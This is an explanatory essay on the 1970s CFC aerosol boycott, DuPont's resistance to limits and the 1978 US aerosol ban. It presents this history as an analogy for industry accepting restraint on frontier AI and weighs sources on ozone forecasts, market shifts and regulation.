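# The 1970s aerosol boycott, DuPont's reversal on CFCs, and what they suggest about restraining frontier AI

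## What were CFCs, and why did scientists raise the alarm in 1974?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later to propel sprays, make foam and clean electronics. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that these gases would destroy part of the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. American shoppers and brands soon turned away from CFC sprays, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, sold them under the brand name Freon. It fought wider limits until 1986, then backed an international cap. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting ozone-depleting chemicals. In March 1988 DuPont announced its support for ending CFC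 production altogether.

One reading of this history is that an industry accepts restraint only when it has a profitable substitute to sell. If that is right, it bears on what would lead AI companies to accept limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the work of training stronger ones).

### What CFCs were for

The refrigerants that CFCs displaced could poison people, and some could explode. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), which US agencies formed to study the ozone question, reported that safety guidelines allowed concentrations in air of 5 parts per million for sulfur dioxide, 25 for ammonia, 100 for methyl chloride and 1,000 for CFCs. CFCs also do not burn or corrode most metals, so manufacturers could seal the motor, the compressor and the refrigerant into one compact unit. According to *There's Money in the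 Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, General Motors' laboratories discovered Freon in the 1920s. By 1938 it had 15 percent of the refrigerant market (Visionlearning, *Scientific Research*).

Spray cans date from the Second World War, when researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found that insecticide worked far better as a fine mist. Once engineers had low-pressure valves and nozzles, CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂) became the standard propellants, the gases that push the contents out of the can. Inside the can, the CFC is a liquid mixed with the product. When the mixture leaves the nozzle, the pressure drops and the CFC boils instantly, breaking the liquid into tiny droplets.

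Sprays accounted for about half of the world's CFC use in 1974. Industry figures for the United States in 1973, which the consultancy Arthur D. Little supplied to the Federal Task Force, add up to about 975 million pounds of CFCs and closely related compounds. About 54 percent went into sprays, 29 percent into refrigeration and air conditioning, 8 percent into foams, 6 percent into solvents, and the rest into plastics. A spray releases its CFCs as soon as someone uses it, while a refrigerator holds them until it leaks or its owner scraps it.

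### The argument of 1974

The argument began with measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock, who had built an extremely sensitive detector for trace gases. On a voyage from England to Antarctica in 1971, he found CFC-11 in every air sample he tested. Rowland (1995) recalled in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that the atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as industry had ever made, which meant that hardly any of it had gone away. Rowland wanted to know what would eventually remove it, and Molina chose the problem when he joined Rowland's laboratory in 1973.

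Three processes clear most gases out of the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up colored gases such as chlorine. Rain washes out gases that dissolve easily. Hydroxyl, a reactive fragment made of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, breaks down nearly all compounds that contain carbon-hydrogen bonds. CFCs are colorless, barely dissolve in water and contain no hydrogen, so none of the three removes them. (This is also why chemists looking for replacements added hydrogen. An HCFC is a CFC-like compound with hydrogen in it, which partly breaks down before it reaches the ozone. An HFC has hydrogen and no chlorine at all.)

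That leaves ultraviolet light, which can split a CFC molecule and free its chlorine. Oxygen and ozone absorb the shortest wavelengths high in the atmosphere, which protects the molecule until it drifts above most of the ozone, to about 25 or 30 kilometers. That is well inside the stratosphere, the layer between roughly 15 and 50 kilometers up. Only a tiny fraction of the gas is that high at any moment, so CFCs last a long time. Early calculations put the average lifetime at 40 to 75 years for CFC-11 and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12.

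A free chlorine atom then goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the resulting chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone. This produces another molecule of ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to destroy more ozone. Stolarski and Cicerone had already described this cycle in 1973 while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Molina and Rowland then identified CFCs as a very large source of chlorine.

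Rowland estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. The Federal Task Force had estimated only thousands, but it was counting the first few days, before the chlorine turns into hydrogen chloride, which is less reactive. Hydroxyl can later free the chlorine to destroy more ozone. Industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs into the air each year, enough to make the fate of a trace gas an environmental question.

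Measurements soon supported parts of the theory. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect stratospheric air and found that CFC-11 thinned out with height much as Molina and Rowland had calculated. Its concentration in the northern hemisphere also rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979, as expected for a gas that lasts 50 to 100 years. This rise was evidence against the possibility that some undiscovered process near the ground was removing the gas.

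Nobody had measured any lost ozone, though. The Federal Task Force thought that past releases had most likely removed between 0.5 and 1 percent of it. Natural swings were much larger, and the task force estimated that scientists could attribute a drop to human activity only if it reached 5 to 10 percent and lasted several years. (Scientists did not report the "hole" over Antarctica until 1985.) So the case for acting in the 1970s rested on a calculation, backed by laboratory chemistry and measurements of the CFCs themselves. Waiting for proof was risky because CFCs take years to drift upward. Even if all releases stopped, the task force expected ozone to keep falling for about a decade and then take possibly a century or more to recover.

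The danger to health comes from UV-B, a band of ultraviolet light that ozone only partly blocks. Each 1 percent loss of ozone generally lets about 2 percent more ultraviolet light reach the ground (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The Federal Task Force compared skin cancer rates at different latitudes, since people nearer the equator get more of this light. It estimated that each 1 percent loss of ozone would eventually cause 2,100 to 15,000 additional cases a year of the more common skin cancers among light-skinned Americans, who then had about 300,000 such cases a year. These cancers kill about 1 percent of patients. The evidence for a link to melanoma, which is far more often fatal, was weaker, and the possible harm to crops and wildlife mostly needed further research.

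### How much ozone would go?

Molina and Rowland's *Nature* paper did not forecast what percentage of ozone would be lost. They soon predicted a loss of 7 to 13 percent, but later accounts disagree about the period it covered. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) gives 100 years, while Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, an article about the National Academy of Sciences' September 1976 report, gives 15. The shorter period is very unlikely to be right, because the same article says the Academy's findings essentially agreed with Rowland and Molina's, and the Academy expected a loss of only 3.5 percent after 50 years.

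In June 1975 the Federal Task Force cited a figure of about 7 percent for the eventual ozone loss, once the atmosphere had fully adjusted. The Academy's best estimate the next year was nearly the same, with a range of 2 to 20 percent. In 1979 an Academy panel calculated a loss of 16.5 percent, half of it within 30 years, according to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980); a British government report expressed doubt that anyone yet knew enough for such estimates to mean much. A later article in Resources gave the Academy's range as 11 to 16 percent and said that skin cancer rates might rise by half.

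The estimates then fell. According to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), the Academy estimated 5 to 9 percent in March 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in February 1984. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the 2 to 4 percent estimate to the Academy's 1982 and 1983 reports, but 1982 is too early for that figure.

The figure swung so much mostly because laboratory measurements of reaction rates kept being revised. The models followed dozens of reactions among chlorine, nitrogen and hydrogen compounds, some of which temporarily hold chlorine in harmless forms, and a new measurement of one rate could move the total by several points. Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the Academy's 1982 report, traced the latest fall, to "perhaps 6 percent", to revised rates for a handful of reactions involving hydroxyl and related compounds. Cicerone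 did not take this as a refutation, since field measurements had supported every element of the original hypothesis and there was no serious doubt that chlorine would deplete ozone strongly at around 40 kilometers. The uncertainty was below 30 kilometers, where several of the important compounds had not yet been detected, and Cicerone expected the estimates to keep oscillating.

The lower numbers were also limited because the forecasts usually assumed that CFC releases would stay at the level of a recent year: 1972 for the task force, 1973 for the Academy's first report, and 1975 for Cicerone's comparison. American production of the two main CFCs had been doubling every five to seven years since the early 1950s. A small predicted ozone loss at constant output was a poor guide to what would happen if output started growing again.

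### Producers, users and two kinds of substitute

Several industries helped make and sell aerosol products such as hairspray. Some companies produced the CFCs, and others made the cans and valves. Fillers put product and propellant together, some for their own brands and some for other companies', and consumer brands such as Johnson Wax sold the cans to shoppers. Six companies produced CFCs in the United States, while a trade association sent a survey in the early 1970s to 268 American companies with filling lines. Americans bought roughly 3 billion spray cans in 1973, and between 50 and 60 percent of them used CFCs. The Federal Task Force's report included industry estimates that connected more than a million jobs with using these chemicals but only about 4,000 with producing them. The larger estimate is probably too high, since a DuPont spokesman in the same year spoke of 200,000 people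 in the industries directly concerned.

DuPont had much more capacity to make CFCs than any other American company. The task force's list of plant capacities for 1973 gives it 500 million pounds a year out of a US total of 1,195 million, or 42 percent. Allied Chemical came next with 310 million. Maxwell and Briscoe put DuPont's share higher, at more than half of US capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. For the United States, 42 percent is the safer figure because it rests on a company-by-company list. DuPont's share of world capacity was also very large for a single firm, given that at least 48 foreign companies made CFCs.

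Companies that used CFCs in their own goods could switch to anything that did the same job, whoever sold it, but a CFC producer needed a replacement it could make and sell at a profit itself. In 1975, for example, a deodorant brand could already use a bottle with a hand pump. The pump produced larger droplets and tired the user's finger, but Arthur D. Little's preliminary estimate was that the product would cost two-thirds to three-quarters as much as the CFC version for the same amount of active ingredient. Brands and shoppers therefore had a substitute that was better in some respects, but DuPont lost a sale when they chose it. CFC makers could also lose sales to propane and butane, which were flammable but cheap and worked well in many household sprays. Sprays were unusually exposed to this kind of replacement because about 93 percent of the CFC that escaped from them came from personal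 products, mainly hair care, deodorants and antiperspirants.

HFC-134a is a substitute for both users and producers of CFCs. It is a refrigerant without chlorine, so it does not deplete the ozone layer, though it is a strong greenhouse gas. Car makers adopted it for air conditioning in the 1990s. It works as a substitute for producers because making it takes difficult chemical engineering and a lot of capital, so only a few large companies could attempt it. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's new compounds were expected to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Buyers could accept this because the refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner.

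In 1975 no such product was ready. The producers already sold HCFC-22, which had about 30 percent of the refrigeration market, mainly in home air conditioners and commercial freezers, but using it in cars would have required substantial redesign. DuPont told the Federal Task Force that a completely new compound would take up to ten years and cost $120 million to $150 million for each major product.

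## Did consumers boycott aerosols, and how much did it achieve?

Shoppers could stop buying CFC sprays at once, without waiting ten years for a new compound. Many did, though they were less organized than the word "boycott" suggests. American sprays released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41 percent before the federal ban took effect, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Bad publicity and wary shoppers probably started the decline. But a large part of it came from brands that switched to other propellants, and those brands also had to consider costs and a likely ban.

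### A boycott without an organizer

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a group of environmental lawyers, led the campaign against CFC sprays and asked the government to ban them. Physics Today's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (1975) likewise reported that environmentalists were urging an immediate ban. NRDC's *Saving the Ozone Layer*, a guide from the early 1990s, recalled that millions of Americans had "spontaneously" given up the sprays. It described no organizer, no starting date and no demand that, if met, would have ended the refusal to buy. The guide did credit NRDC with being the first to propose a worldwide phase-out of CFCs, so it would presumably have mentioned a boycott if NRDC had run one.

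News of the *Nature* paper spread within months. Science News' *Freon* (1974) appeared three months after it, in September. The following January, ELR's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), a note in a law journal, reported a frightening forecast by Michael McElroy of Harvard that a tenth of the ozone would be gone within 15 years and skin cancer would rise by 20 percent. A few months later, the Federal Task Force predicted a much slower loss. ELR also reported that ozone had been falling sharply since 1971, but the Task Force put the recent decline at only 1 or 2 percent and thought it was probably natural.

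Television reached many more people. In an episode of the comedy *All in the Family* on February 1, 1975, Mike tells his wife Gloria that he does not want to bring children into a world that is getting worse. He calls her hair spray a killer because the gas inside destroys ozone. About 43 million people watched, roughly a fifth of the country. Hair spray was a good example, since hair products released 44 percent of the CFCs from sprays. Nobody knows how many viewers then changed what they bought.

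People who wanted to avoid CFCs had trouble telling which cans contained them. Even lawmakers got bad information. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record a legislator's intern telling an April hearing that about 80 percent of aerosols used CFCs, when the true share was closer to half. The simplest course for worried shoppers was to avoid all spray cans, which hurt companies that had never used CFCs or had already dropped them. The Federal Task Force wanted labels on CFC sprays right away, partly to protect those companies. Two years later, Time's *Son of Aerosol* reported that the controversy had hurt sales of all kinds of aerosols.

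### The petition, the states and Johnson Wax

NRDC had filed its petition on November 20, 1974, with the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates dangerous household goods. On July 10, 1975, CPSC announced that it had denied the petition by 3 votes to 2. NJIT's chronology gives the reason as a lack of evidence that CFCs harm ozone. The commission itself gave a narrower reason, that the Federal Task Force had advised regulators to wait for the National Academy of Sciences report, then expected the following spring. The denial was "without prejudice", so NRDC could ask again, and in November 1976 CPSC reversed itself and granted the petition.

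A yes vote in 1975 would have achieved less than it seemed, because the commission decided in another 3–2 vote that it had no power over the propellants in food, drugs, cosmetics or pesticides. That excluded deodorants and hair sprays, which released most of the CFCs. The commission could have acted on household cleaners, but most of them already used other propellants.

Only a few states acted sooner. Legislators introduced bills in a dozen states. In June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays, and New York required companies to label theirs. A year later those two were still the only states with such laws, according to *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, a talk by the DuPont researcher Richard Ward that a perfume trade magazine printed in 1976. Ward said that industry opposed state laws because any action should be national or even international, and because only the federal government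 had the technical staff to judge the science. Oregon had about 1 percent of the American population, so its ban can explain very little of the national fall directly. New York's labels may have mattered more, since shoppers in a large market could use them to avoid CFC sprays.

On June 17, 1975, between Oregon's debate and the commission's vote, S. C. Johnson & Son's chief executive, Sam Johnson, announced that the company had removed CFCs from its production lines "effective today". The company, then widely known as Johnson Wax, was the country's fifth-largest aerosol maker. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a news conference full of national reporters. In full-page advertisements, the company said it was acting in "a period of uncertainty and scientific inquiry" and promised labels telling customers to "use with confidence".

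SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, the company's own history of the decision, gives no figure for how much CFC Johnson Wax was still using. The amount was probably small compared with what the deodorant and hair spray brands used, because household products released only about 3 percent of the CFCs from American sprays. But the company lost some business abroad when it stopped selling aerosols in several countries where it had no alternative propellant and left the British antiperspirant market, where it was the leader. The change also took longer in some places than "effective today" suggests. The Press' *Aerosol changes* (1975) reported in September that Johnson's Wax in New Zealand was removing CFCs from all but one of its sprays and was still reformulating the last.

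SC Johnson presents the decision as a matter of conscience, and it may have been, but there was also a business case. Company scientists found that propane and isobutane, which are among the cheapest gases, worked well as replacements, and the company says it eventually saved millions of dollars. A brand whose cans contain little or no CFC also has good reason to say so when shoppers are starting to avoid all aerosols.

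Other executives were furious with Sam Johnson. Some called him reckless and irresponsible, and he used to say that one chief executive stood up in a meeting and shouted that Johnson was going to ruin the entire industry. Another executive argued for waiting until a longer study had settled the science. Other large consumer companies still followed Johnson, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

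DuPont could not change course as quickly as customers such as Johnson Wax, which only needed a propellant that worked and could buy one from another company. By mid-1976, DuPont's researchers had made trial versions of all the major spray products with HCFC-22 and a related compound, HCFC-142b. Some of these versions were still in storage tests, and HCFC-142b was flammable. DuPont was also looking for compounds that would perform better or cost less. Ward called all this a contingency plan and saw no good reason yet for brands to move away from the existing CFCs. A DuPont spokesman later complained that the federal timetable left the company without a short-term replacement to sell for aerosols.

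### How much of the fall came from shoppers?

CFC releases from sprays can fall because people buy fewer cans or because the cans contain less CFC. Both happened.

| United States | 1973 | About 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs released from sprays | 511 million pounds | about 300 million pounds |
| Spray cans sold in a year | about 3 billion | about 2.4 billion |
| Share of cans using CFCs | 50 to 60 percent | a third to a half |

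The later sales figure comes from CPSC, which announced a planned ban jointly with two other agencies in May 1977. Can sales had therefore fallen by about 20 percent. If the average can had still held as much CFC as before, the drop in sales would have cut releases by roughly 100 million pounds, or about half of the actual fall. The other half would have come from brands that switched propellants or used less propellant. CPSC estimated that the ban would affect a third to a half of cans, while Time put the share with CFCs at about a third.

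This split is only a rough guide. Shoppers may have given up deodorant sprays faster than spray paint, in which case each can they stopped buying removed more CFC than the split implies. The two halves are also linked, because brands that changed their propellant were often trying to keep their customers.

It is harder to say why people bought fewer cans. Industry representatives told the Federal Task Force that sales fell by 5 to 10 percent in 1974, after growing by 10.5 percent in 1972. But the Task Force's report also includes a trade association's table in which sales of non-food sprays rise by about 3 percent in 1974. The 1974 column may be a forecast, because almost every product in the table grows by a small, even step. If sales did fall that year, concern about ozone can explain only part of the drop, because the *Nature* paper did not appear until June and NRDC's petition came in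 late November. *Chemical Marketing Reporter*, a trade paper, reported in April that a CFC shortage was just starting to ease. Hair spray sales had also stopped growing well before anyone worried about ozone. Americans bought 490 million cans in 1970 and 460 million in both 1972 and 1973.

World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10 percent a year, but in 1975 it fell by about 15 percent. Resources attributed the fall to adverse publicity. All of the decrease was in the United States, which used about half of the world's CFCs, so American use must have dropped by around 30 percent.

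Shoppers probably did not cause all of the 15 percent drop in CFC output in 1975. World output of the two main CFCs was 1.7 billion pounds in 1973, and 15 percent of that is about 255 million pounds. Spray releases fell by only 211 million pounds from 1973 to 1977. So unless sprays fell very far in 1975 and then partly recovered, some of that year's decrease must have been in refrigerants, foams and solvents, or in companies' stocks, which the boycott had little to do with.

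### Recession, cheap gas and other explanations

The United States was in recession from late 1973 until March 1975, which would have reduced sales of cars and refrigerators as well as deodorant. The recession is a good explanation for part of the drop in 1975, but not for why spray releases were still so low in 1977, after two years of recovery, or why the share of cans with CFCs had shrunk. Western Europe and Japan also had recessions, yet the 1975 decrease in CFC use was entirely American. The comparison is imperfect because other countries had more room to grow, and a growing market can hide the effect of a recession. Americans were buying about 13 spray cans per person in 1970, while Western Europeans bought about 4. Still, the American scare over ozone fits the pattern better than a worldwide downturn.

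Price alone is a poor explanation for the sudden reversal in American CFC production in 1975, because the main alternative propellants, propane and butane, were already cheap while that production was growing fast. Some companies had been switching to them for years, and others had reduced the amount of propellant in each can. By 1975 about 85 percent of insecticide sprays used these hydrocarbons. One major producer told the Federal Task Force that it had put them in everything except indoor foggers, fungicides for ornamental plants and dry antiperspirants. Their low price does help explain why brands could react so fast once they wanted to, and why they had little reason to go back.

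Aerosols also raised other safety concerns. In November 1973 a consumer group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, asked CPSC to investigate a wide range of aerosol hazards, including exploding containers. Another petition sought a ban on the cooking spray Pam, alleging that teenagers had died after deliberately inhaling it. Then, in August 1974, CPSC (1974) announced a ban on most household sprays containing vinyl chloride, a propellant that researchers had linked to a rare liver cancer. The affected products were mainly paints, adhesives and solvents, and the agency believed that manufacturers had already stopped using the chemical in new cans.

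These reports could easily have put people off sprays in general, and sales figures don't show which worry was responsible. But the reports don't explain why brands dropped CFCs in particular. Vinyl chloride was a competing propellant, so its removal should, if anything, have helped CFCs.

The expected federal ban probably matters most for the later years. In June 1975 the Federal Task Force suggested that restrictions could begin by January 1978, and agencies started proposing rules in the autumn of 1976. Time reported that Gillette and some other companies began moving to pumps in 1976 because they expected a ban. The 1977 figure of 300 million pounds therefore partly reflects decisions companies made in anticipation of federal action, although no federal ban was yet in force. This explanation is weaker for 1975, because nearly half the year had passed before the task force reported, and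 its advice depended on what the Academy would find.

The ozone scare was probably the main reason CFC sprays began to decline in 1975. We can't tell from these totals how much of the 41 percent decline would have happened without any threat of regulation.

The direct benefit to the ozone layer was small. The fall of 211 million pounds in yearly releases equaled about 12 percent of world CFC output in 1973. Ward cited calculations that letting American sprays continue until 1978, to allow research first, would destroy at most a little over 0.1 percent of the ozone. He compared the effect on a person on the ground to moving about eight miles south. DuPont had an interest in making delay look harmless, but the low number is believable because the calculation covered one use in one country for about two years. By the same reasoning, a partial American boycott over a few years could not save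 much ozone either. The boycott had larger effects on the market and on the cost of a ban.

### Why it was so easy to switch

A shopper who gave up a CFC deodorant lost almost nothing. Sticks and roll-ons had been on sale for years, often on the same shelf, and a can ran out quickly, so nobody had to throw away anything valuable. Pumps were less comfortable to use but cheaper. In 1977 the CPSC estimated that consumers might save $58 million to $240 million by switching from CFC sprays. Shoppers who bought a can with a new propellant did not have to change their habits.

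This may also be why the boycott needed no organizer. Organizers are most useful when people must give up something they want and need to know that others will do the same. Each person could give up aerosols without waiting for others or making any real sacrifice, and could go back to them at any time.

Hair spray was the harder case. Several companies sold it in pump bottles, but pumps had only a small share of the market in 1975. Hydrocarbon propellants gave a fine mist but were dangerous near a flame. The Federal Task Force warned of a "blowtorch effect" and advised against using them in personal products, although mixtures with water could be made safe. Compressed gases such as nitrogen and carbon dioxide gave a cold, wet spray and lost pressure as the can emptied. In 1977 Robert Abplanalp, who had made millions from the aerosol valve, showed off a new valve called Aquasol. It kept butane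 and a watery product apart until they met in the nozzle, and Time reported that the resulting spray would not burn.

By October 1978, when the federal ban began, so many brands had already changed propellants or moved to pumps that EPA told consumers they might not notice any difference in their favorite sprays. But pumps did not replace aerosols in the long run, at least for deodorant. The Los Angeles Times' *Personal Care Sprays Curbed in Smog Fight*, a report on California's smog rules, said that in 1989, 41 percent of deodorant buyers used sticks, 29 percent roll-ons, 25 percent aerosols, and 5 percent pumps or anything else. By then, the aerosols mostly used propellants such as butane and propane, which contribute to smog.

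## How was the 1978 ban made, and why did restraint stop at aerosols?

Federal agencies issued the rule in March 1978, nearly three years after the Federal Task Force reported. Many brands had already dropped CFCs by the time the ban began that October. It covered CFCs only as propellants in sprays that the agencies judged nonessential. EPA then tried and failed to cap the other uses, mainly cooling, foams and solvents. The plan probably failed mainly because people could easily replace a CFC deodorant but not a CFC refrigerant, though the 1980 election and lower forecasts of ozone loss also hurt it.

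### From the task force to the rule

The task force had advised regulators to wait for the National Academy of Sciences. In September 1976 the Academy's committee agreed that CFCs destroy ozone and expected the government would eventually have to restrict some if not most CFC sprays, but it recommended waiting up to two years for more research. TIME thought the delay made sense, because at 1973 rates of release two years would add no more than a sixth of 1 percent to the ozone loss. The agencies spent most of those two years writing rules.

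Three agencies regulated spray cans. According to CPSC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for about 85 percent of the products with CFC propellants, including deodorants, antiperspirants, hair sprays and colognes. EPA was responsible for pesticides and industrial sprays, and CPSC for household cleaners and air fresheners.

In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave EPA broad authority over aerosols. When CPSC granted NRDC's petition that November, it told its staff to prepare a ban but said it might stop if EPA acted soon enough. EPA did, and its rule also covered household products. But the act exempted food, drugs and cosmetics, so FDA had to write a separate rule under older law for the largest group of sprays.

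Before the ban took effect, federal agencies required warning labels that they hoped would persuade shoppers to cut back on CFC products. FDA described the labels in its final rule, copied in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), a folder of White House files. FDA proposed its labels in November 1976, adopted them in April 1977 and enforced them from the end of October. CPSC's labels for household products became compulsory in February 1978, and EPA required pesticide makers to name CFCs on the can.

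On May 13, 1977, FDA and EPA formally proposed the ban itself. The final rules of March 17, 1978 kept the same three dates:

- From October 15, 1978, chemical companies could no longer make CFCs for most aerosols.
- From December 15, 1978, companies could no longer fill those aerosols with CFC propellants.
- From April 15, 1979, companies could no longer ship the remaining cans across state lines.

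Shops could sell whatever they already had. This sequence let each part of the industry use up its stocks. It also started with the step that was easiest to police, because by then only five American companies made CFCs in bulk.

The agencies exempted sprays they considered essential. The May 1977 proposal listed asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, a spray for preserving cell samples, a warning device for mines, release agents for some plastic molds, and certain sprays against flying insects. FDA later removed the cell preservative from its list and added an inhaled drug, ergotamine tartrate. By October 1978 EPA's list also included cleaning sprays for electrical equipment and products for aircraft maintenance.

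The ban also had a less obvious gap. It applied only to propellants, so companies could still put CFCs in a spray can as a solvent or an active ingredient, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Some pressurized products also fell outside the narrow definition of an aerosol propellant. EPA did not ban CFC noise horns and plastic party streamers until 1993.

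Even so, the agencies expected the ban to eliminate about 60 percent of American CFC emissions. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) put the reduction at nearly half of American CFC consumption. Both figures can be right, because sprays release their gas at once and so made up a larger share of emissions than of consumption.

### Objections to acting so soon

The FDA received 70 comments on its proposal. Of those that addressed the ban in general, 27 supported it and 7 opposed it. The American Medical Association was in favor. The American Chemical Society objected that no earlier regulation had rested on an "unverified scientific projection" and called this "a very dangerous precedent". It argued that a delay of a year or two would do very little harm to the ozone, as the Academy had also found.

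FDA replied that the law did not require it to wait for actual injury, and that nobody knew when scientists would settle the remaining questions. The latest evidence had also raised the forecast of eventual ozone loss, from the Academy's 7 percent to NASA's 1977 estimate of 10.8 to 16.5 percent. The first deadline fell just after the Academy's two years ran out, so researchers were getting the extra time anyway. FDA promised to delay or withdraw the rule if they found that CFCs were harmless.

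That is a good answer to the chemists' main complaint. The forecast was unverified, but the rule was fairly easy to reverse, because companies could have gone back to filling cans with CFCs if the science had changed.

Some commenters wanted FDA to postpone the ban until December 1980, partly because the producers' replacements were not ready. HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b, which DuPont had been trying out in sprays, had caused mutations in bacteria in the Ames test, a quick screen for chemicals that may cause cancer. DuPont and Allied Chemical recommended keeping both chemicals out of consumer aerosols until further tests showed they were safe, and those tests might not be finished until late 1979.

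The FDA refused to wait for companies to develop new propellants for nonessential products. It reasoned that shoppers could buy pumps and other alternatives, and that it could not justify more damage to the ozone in the meantime. So the government imposed the ban when users had several substitutes, although CFC producers had no new one they were willing to recommend.

The same commenters argued that a delay would do less harm because sales of CFC propellants had already fallen by 40 percent. FDA saw the decline as a sign that the public supported the ban, and noted that world production had not dropped much. One person asked FDA to stop the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from making CFCs for aerosols, but the agency had no legal power to do so.

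### What the ban was expected to cost

EPA estimated that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years. Consumers were expected to save $58 million to $240 million a year because products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. The savings estimate appears to come from multiplying that price difference by the roughly 800 million to 1.2 billion cans the ban affected each year, which gives about $64 million to $228 million.

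Switching to a cheaper product saves consumers less if they don't like it as much. FDA roughly estimated that consumers would lose $228 million from no longer finding products they wanted, and expected this loss to shrink as substitutes improved. It also expected a shortage of pumps. American companies were making about 300 million a year and could perhaps double that, which would still be too few. FDA suggested that manufacturers sell refills, so that one pump could serve two or three bottles of hair spray.

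FDA agreed with a trade association that most of the economic burden would fall on the companies that marketed sprays. Competition among the many cosmetics firms would force them to pass on some of the savings from cheaper propellants. The costs were small for a rule that removed the largest use of an industrial chemical, and many of the companies that had to pay were already changing their products. Restricting CFCs in refrigerators would be more expensive, and fewer of the affected companies would already be changing their products.

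### The 1980 plan to cap the other uses

The agencies had also intended to regulate other uses of CFCs, and in May 1977 they said they would propose rules the following year. They held public meetings on refrigerants, foams and solvents in October 1977 and February 1978. But by October 1978 EPA was promising only to decide sometime in 1979 whether such rules were needed, and it did not announce a plan until April 1980.

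EPA had the legal power to go beyond aerosols. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health or welfare. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) explains that the agency did not have to find that any harm had occurred. But it had to consider whether controls were feasible and what they would cost, and that test was much harder to meet for car air conditioners than for deodorants.

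At an international meeting in Oslo, EPA's deputy administrator, Barbara Blum, announced that the United States would propose holding CFC production at its 1979 level, about 551 million pounds a year (Blum, 1980, *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). She cited the Academy's latest ozone forecast and called for "rapid, parallel actions" by every producing country.

EPA published the details on October 7, 1980, in an advance notice, a formal step before a proposed rule. The law professor Robert Rabin had been a fellow at EPA while it prepared the notice, and he favored its approach. *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Rabin 1981) described three options: wait and see, stop growth, or make large cuts. EPA chose to stop growth first and to make large cuts only when other producing countries did the same.

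EPA wanted to do this with tradable permits. It would set a national total and issue permits to match, counted in pounds and adjusted for each compound's chlorine content. Companies that used CFCs could then trade the permits, so those with cheap alternatives would sell to those that badly needed CFCs. EPA could enforce most of this by checking the sales records of the five producers.

This meant officials would not have to decide which foams or refrigerators were essential, as they had with sprays, or write technical standards for each industry. The research group Rand found that such standards would cost about twice as much as permits for the same reduction. It also found that no such standard was feasible for car air conditioning or building insulation with existing technology, and that CFC use would keep growing even if EPA adopted every feasible one.

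The plan had a serious weakness because most CFCs came from other countries. EPA calculated that if the United States cut its emissions by 70 percent and nobody else acted, the eventual ozone loss would be 26 percent instead of 32 percent. (These figures are higher than the Academy's because they assume emissions would grow until 1990.) American companies would have borne all the cost for a fairly small part of the solution. A freeze was much cheaper than a 70 percent cut, but its direct effect would also have been smaller. Rabin thought its main value was to keep other governments from using American inaction as an excuse.

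### Why the plan failed

Four weeks after EPA published the notice, Ronald Reagan defeated President Carter. The new administration neither turned the plan into a rule nor withdrew it. According to NJIT, hearings in Washington in July 1981 dealt with how to protect small businesses from possible CFC regulation.

NRDC sued EPA in 1984. It argued that EPA's 1980 notice amounted to an official finding that CFCs threatened the stratosphere, and that EPA therefore had to either issue regulations or formally drop the plan. In 1985 NRDC, EPA and the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, reached a settlement that gave EPA until May 1987 to propose a decision. In January 1986 EPA replaced the notice with a program of research, workshops and international talks.

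The election mattered, but it doesn't fully explain why restraint stopped at aerosols. Carter's agencies had already missed their own 1978 target for proposing wider rules. Other countries had no such change of government, yet they also banned sprays without restricting refrigerators.

Falling forecasts of ozone loss gave officials a reason to wait. Rabin noted in early 1981 that new laboratory data might bring the Academy's forecast down from 16.5 percent to about 10, and the Academy's own 1982 estimate was 5 to 9 percent. But the Academy had forecast about 7 percent in 1976, when the agencies decided to ban CFC sprays, so something besides the science must explain why a similar forecast didn't lead to action against refrigerants. Looking back in 1988, EPA also played down the swings in the forecasts. Predictions from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory's model had averaged a 12.4 percent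 loss over the years, were usually within about 4 points of that, and had never shown a gain.

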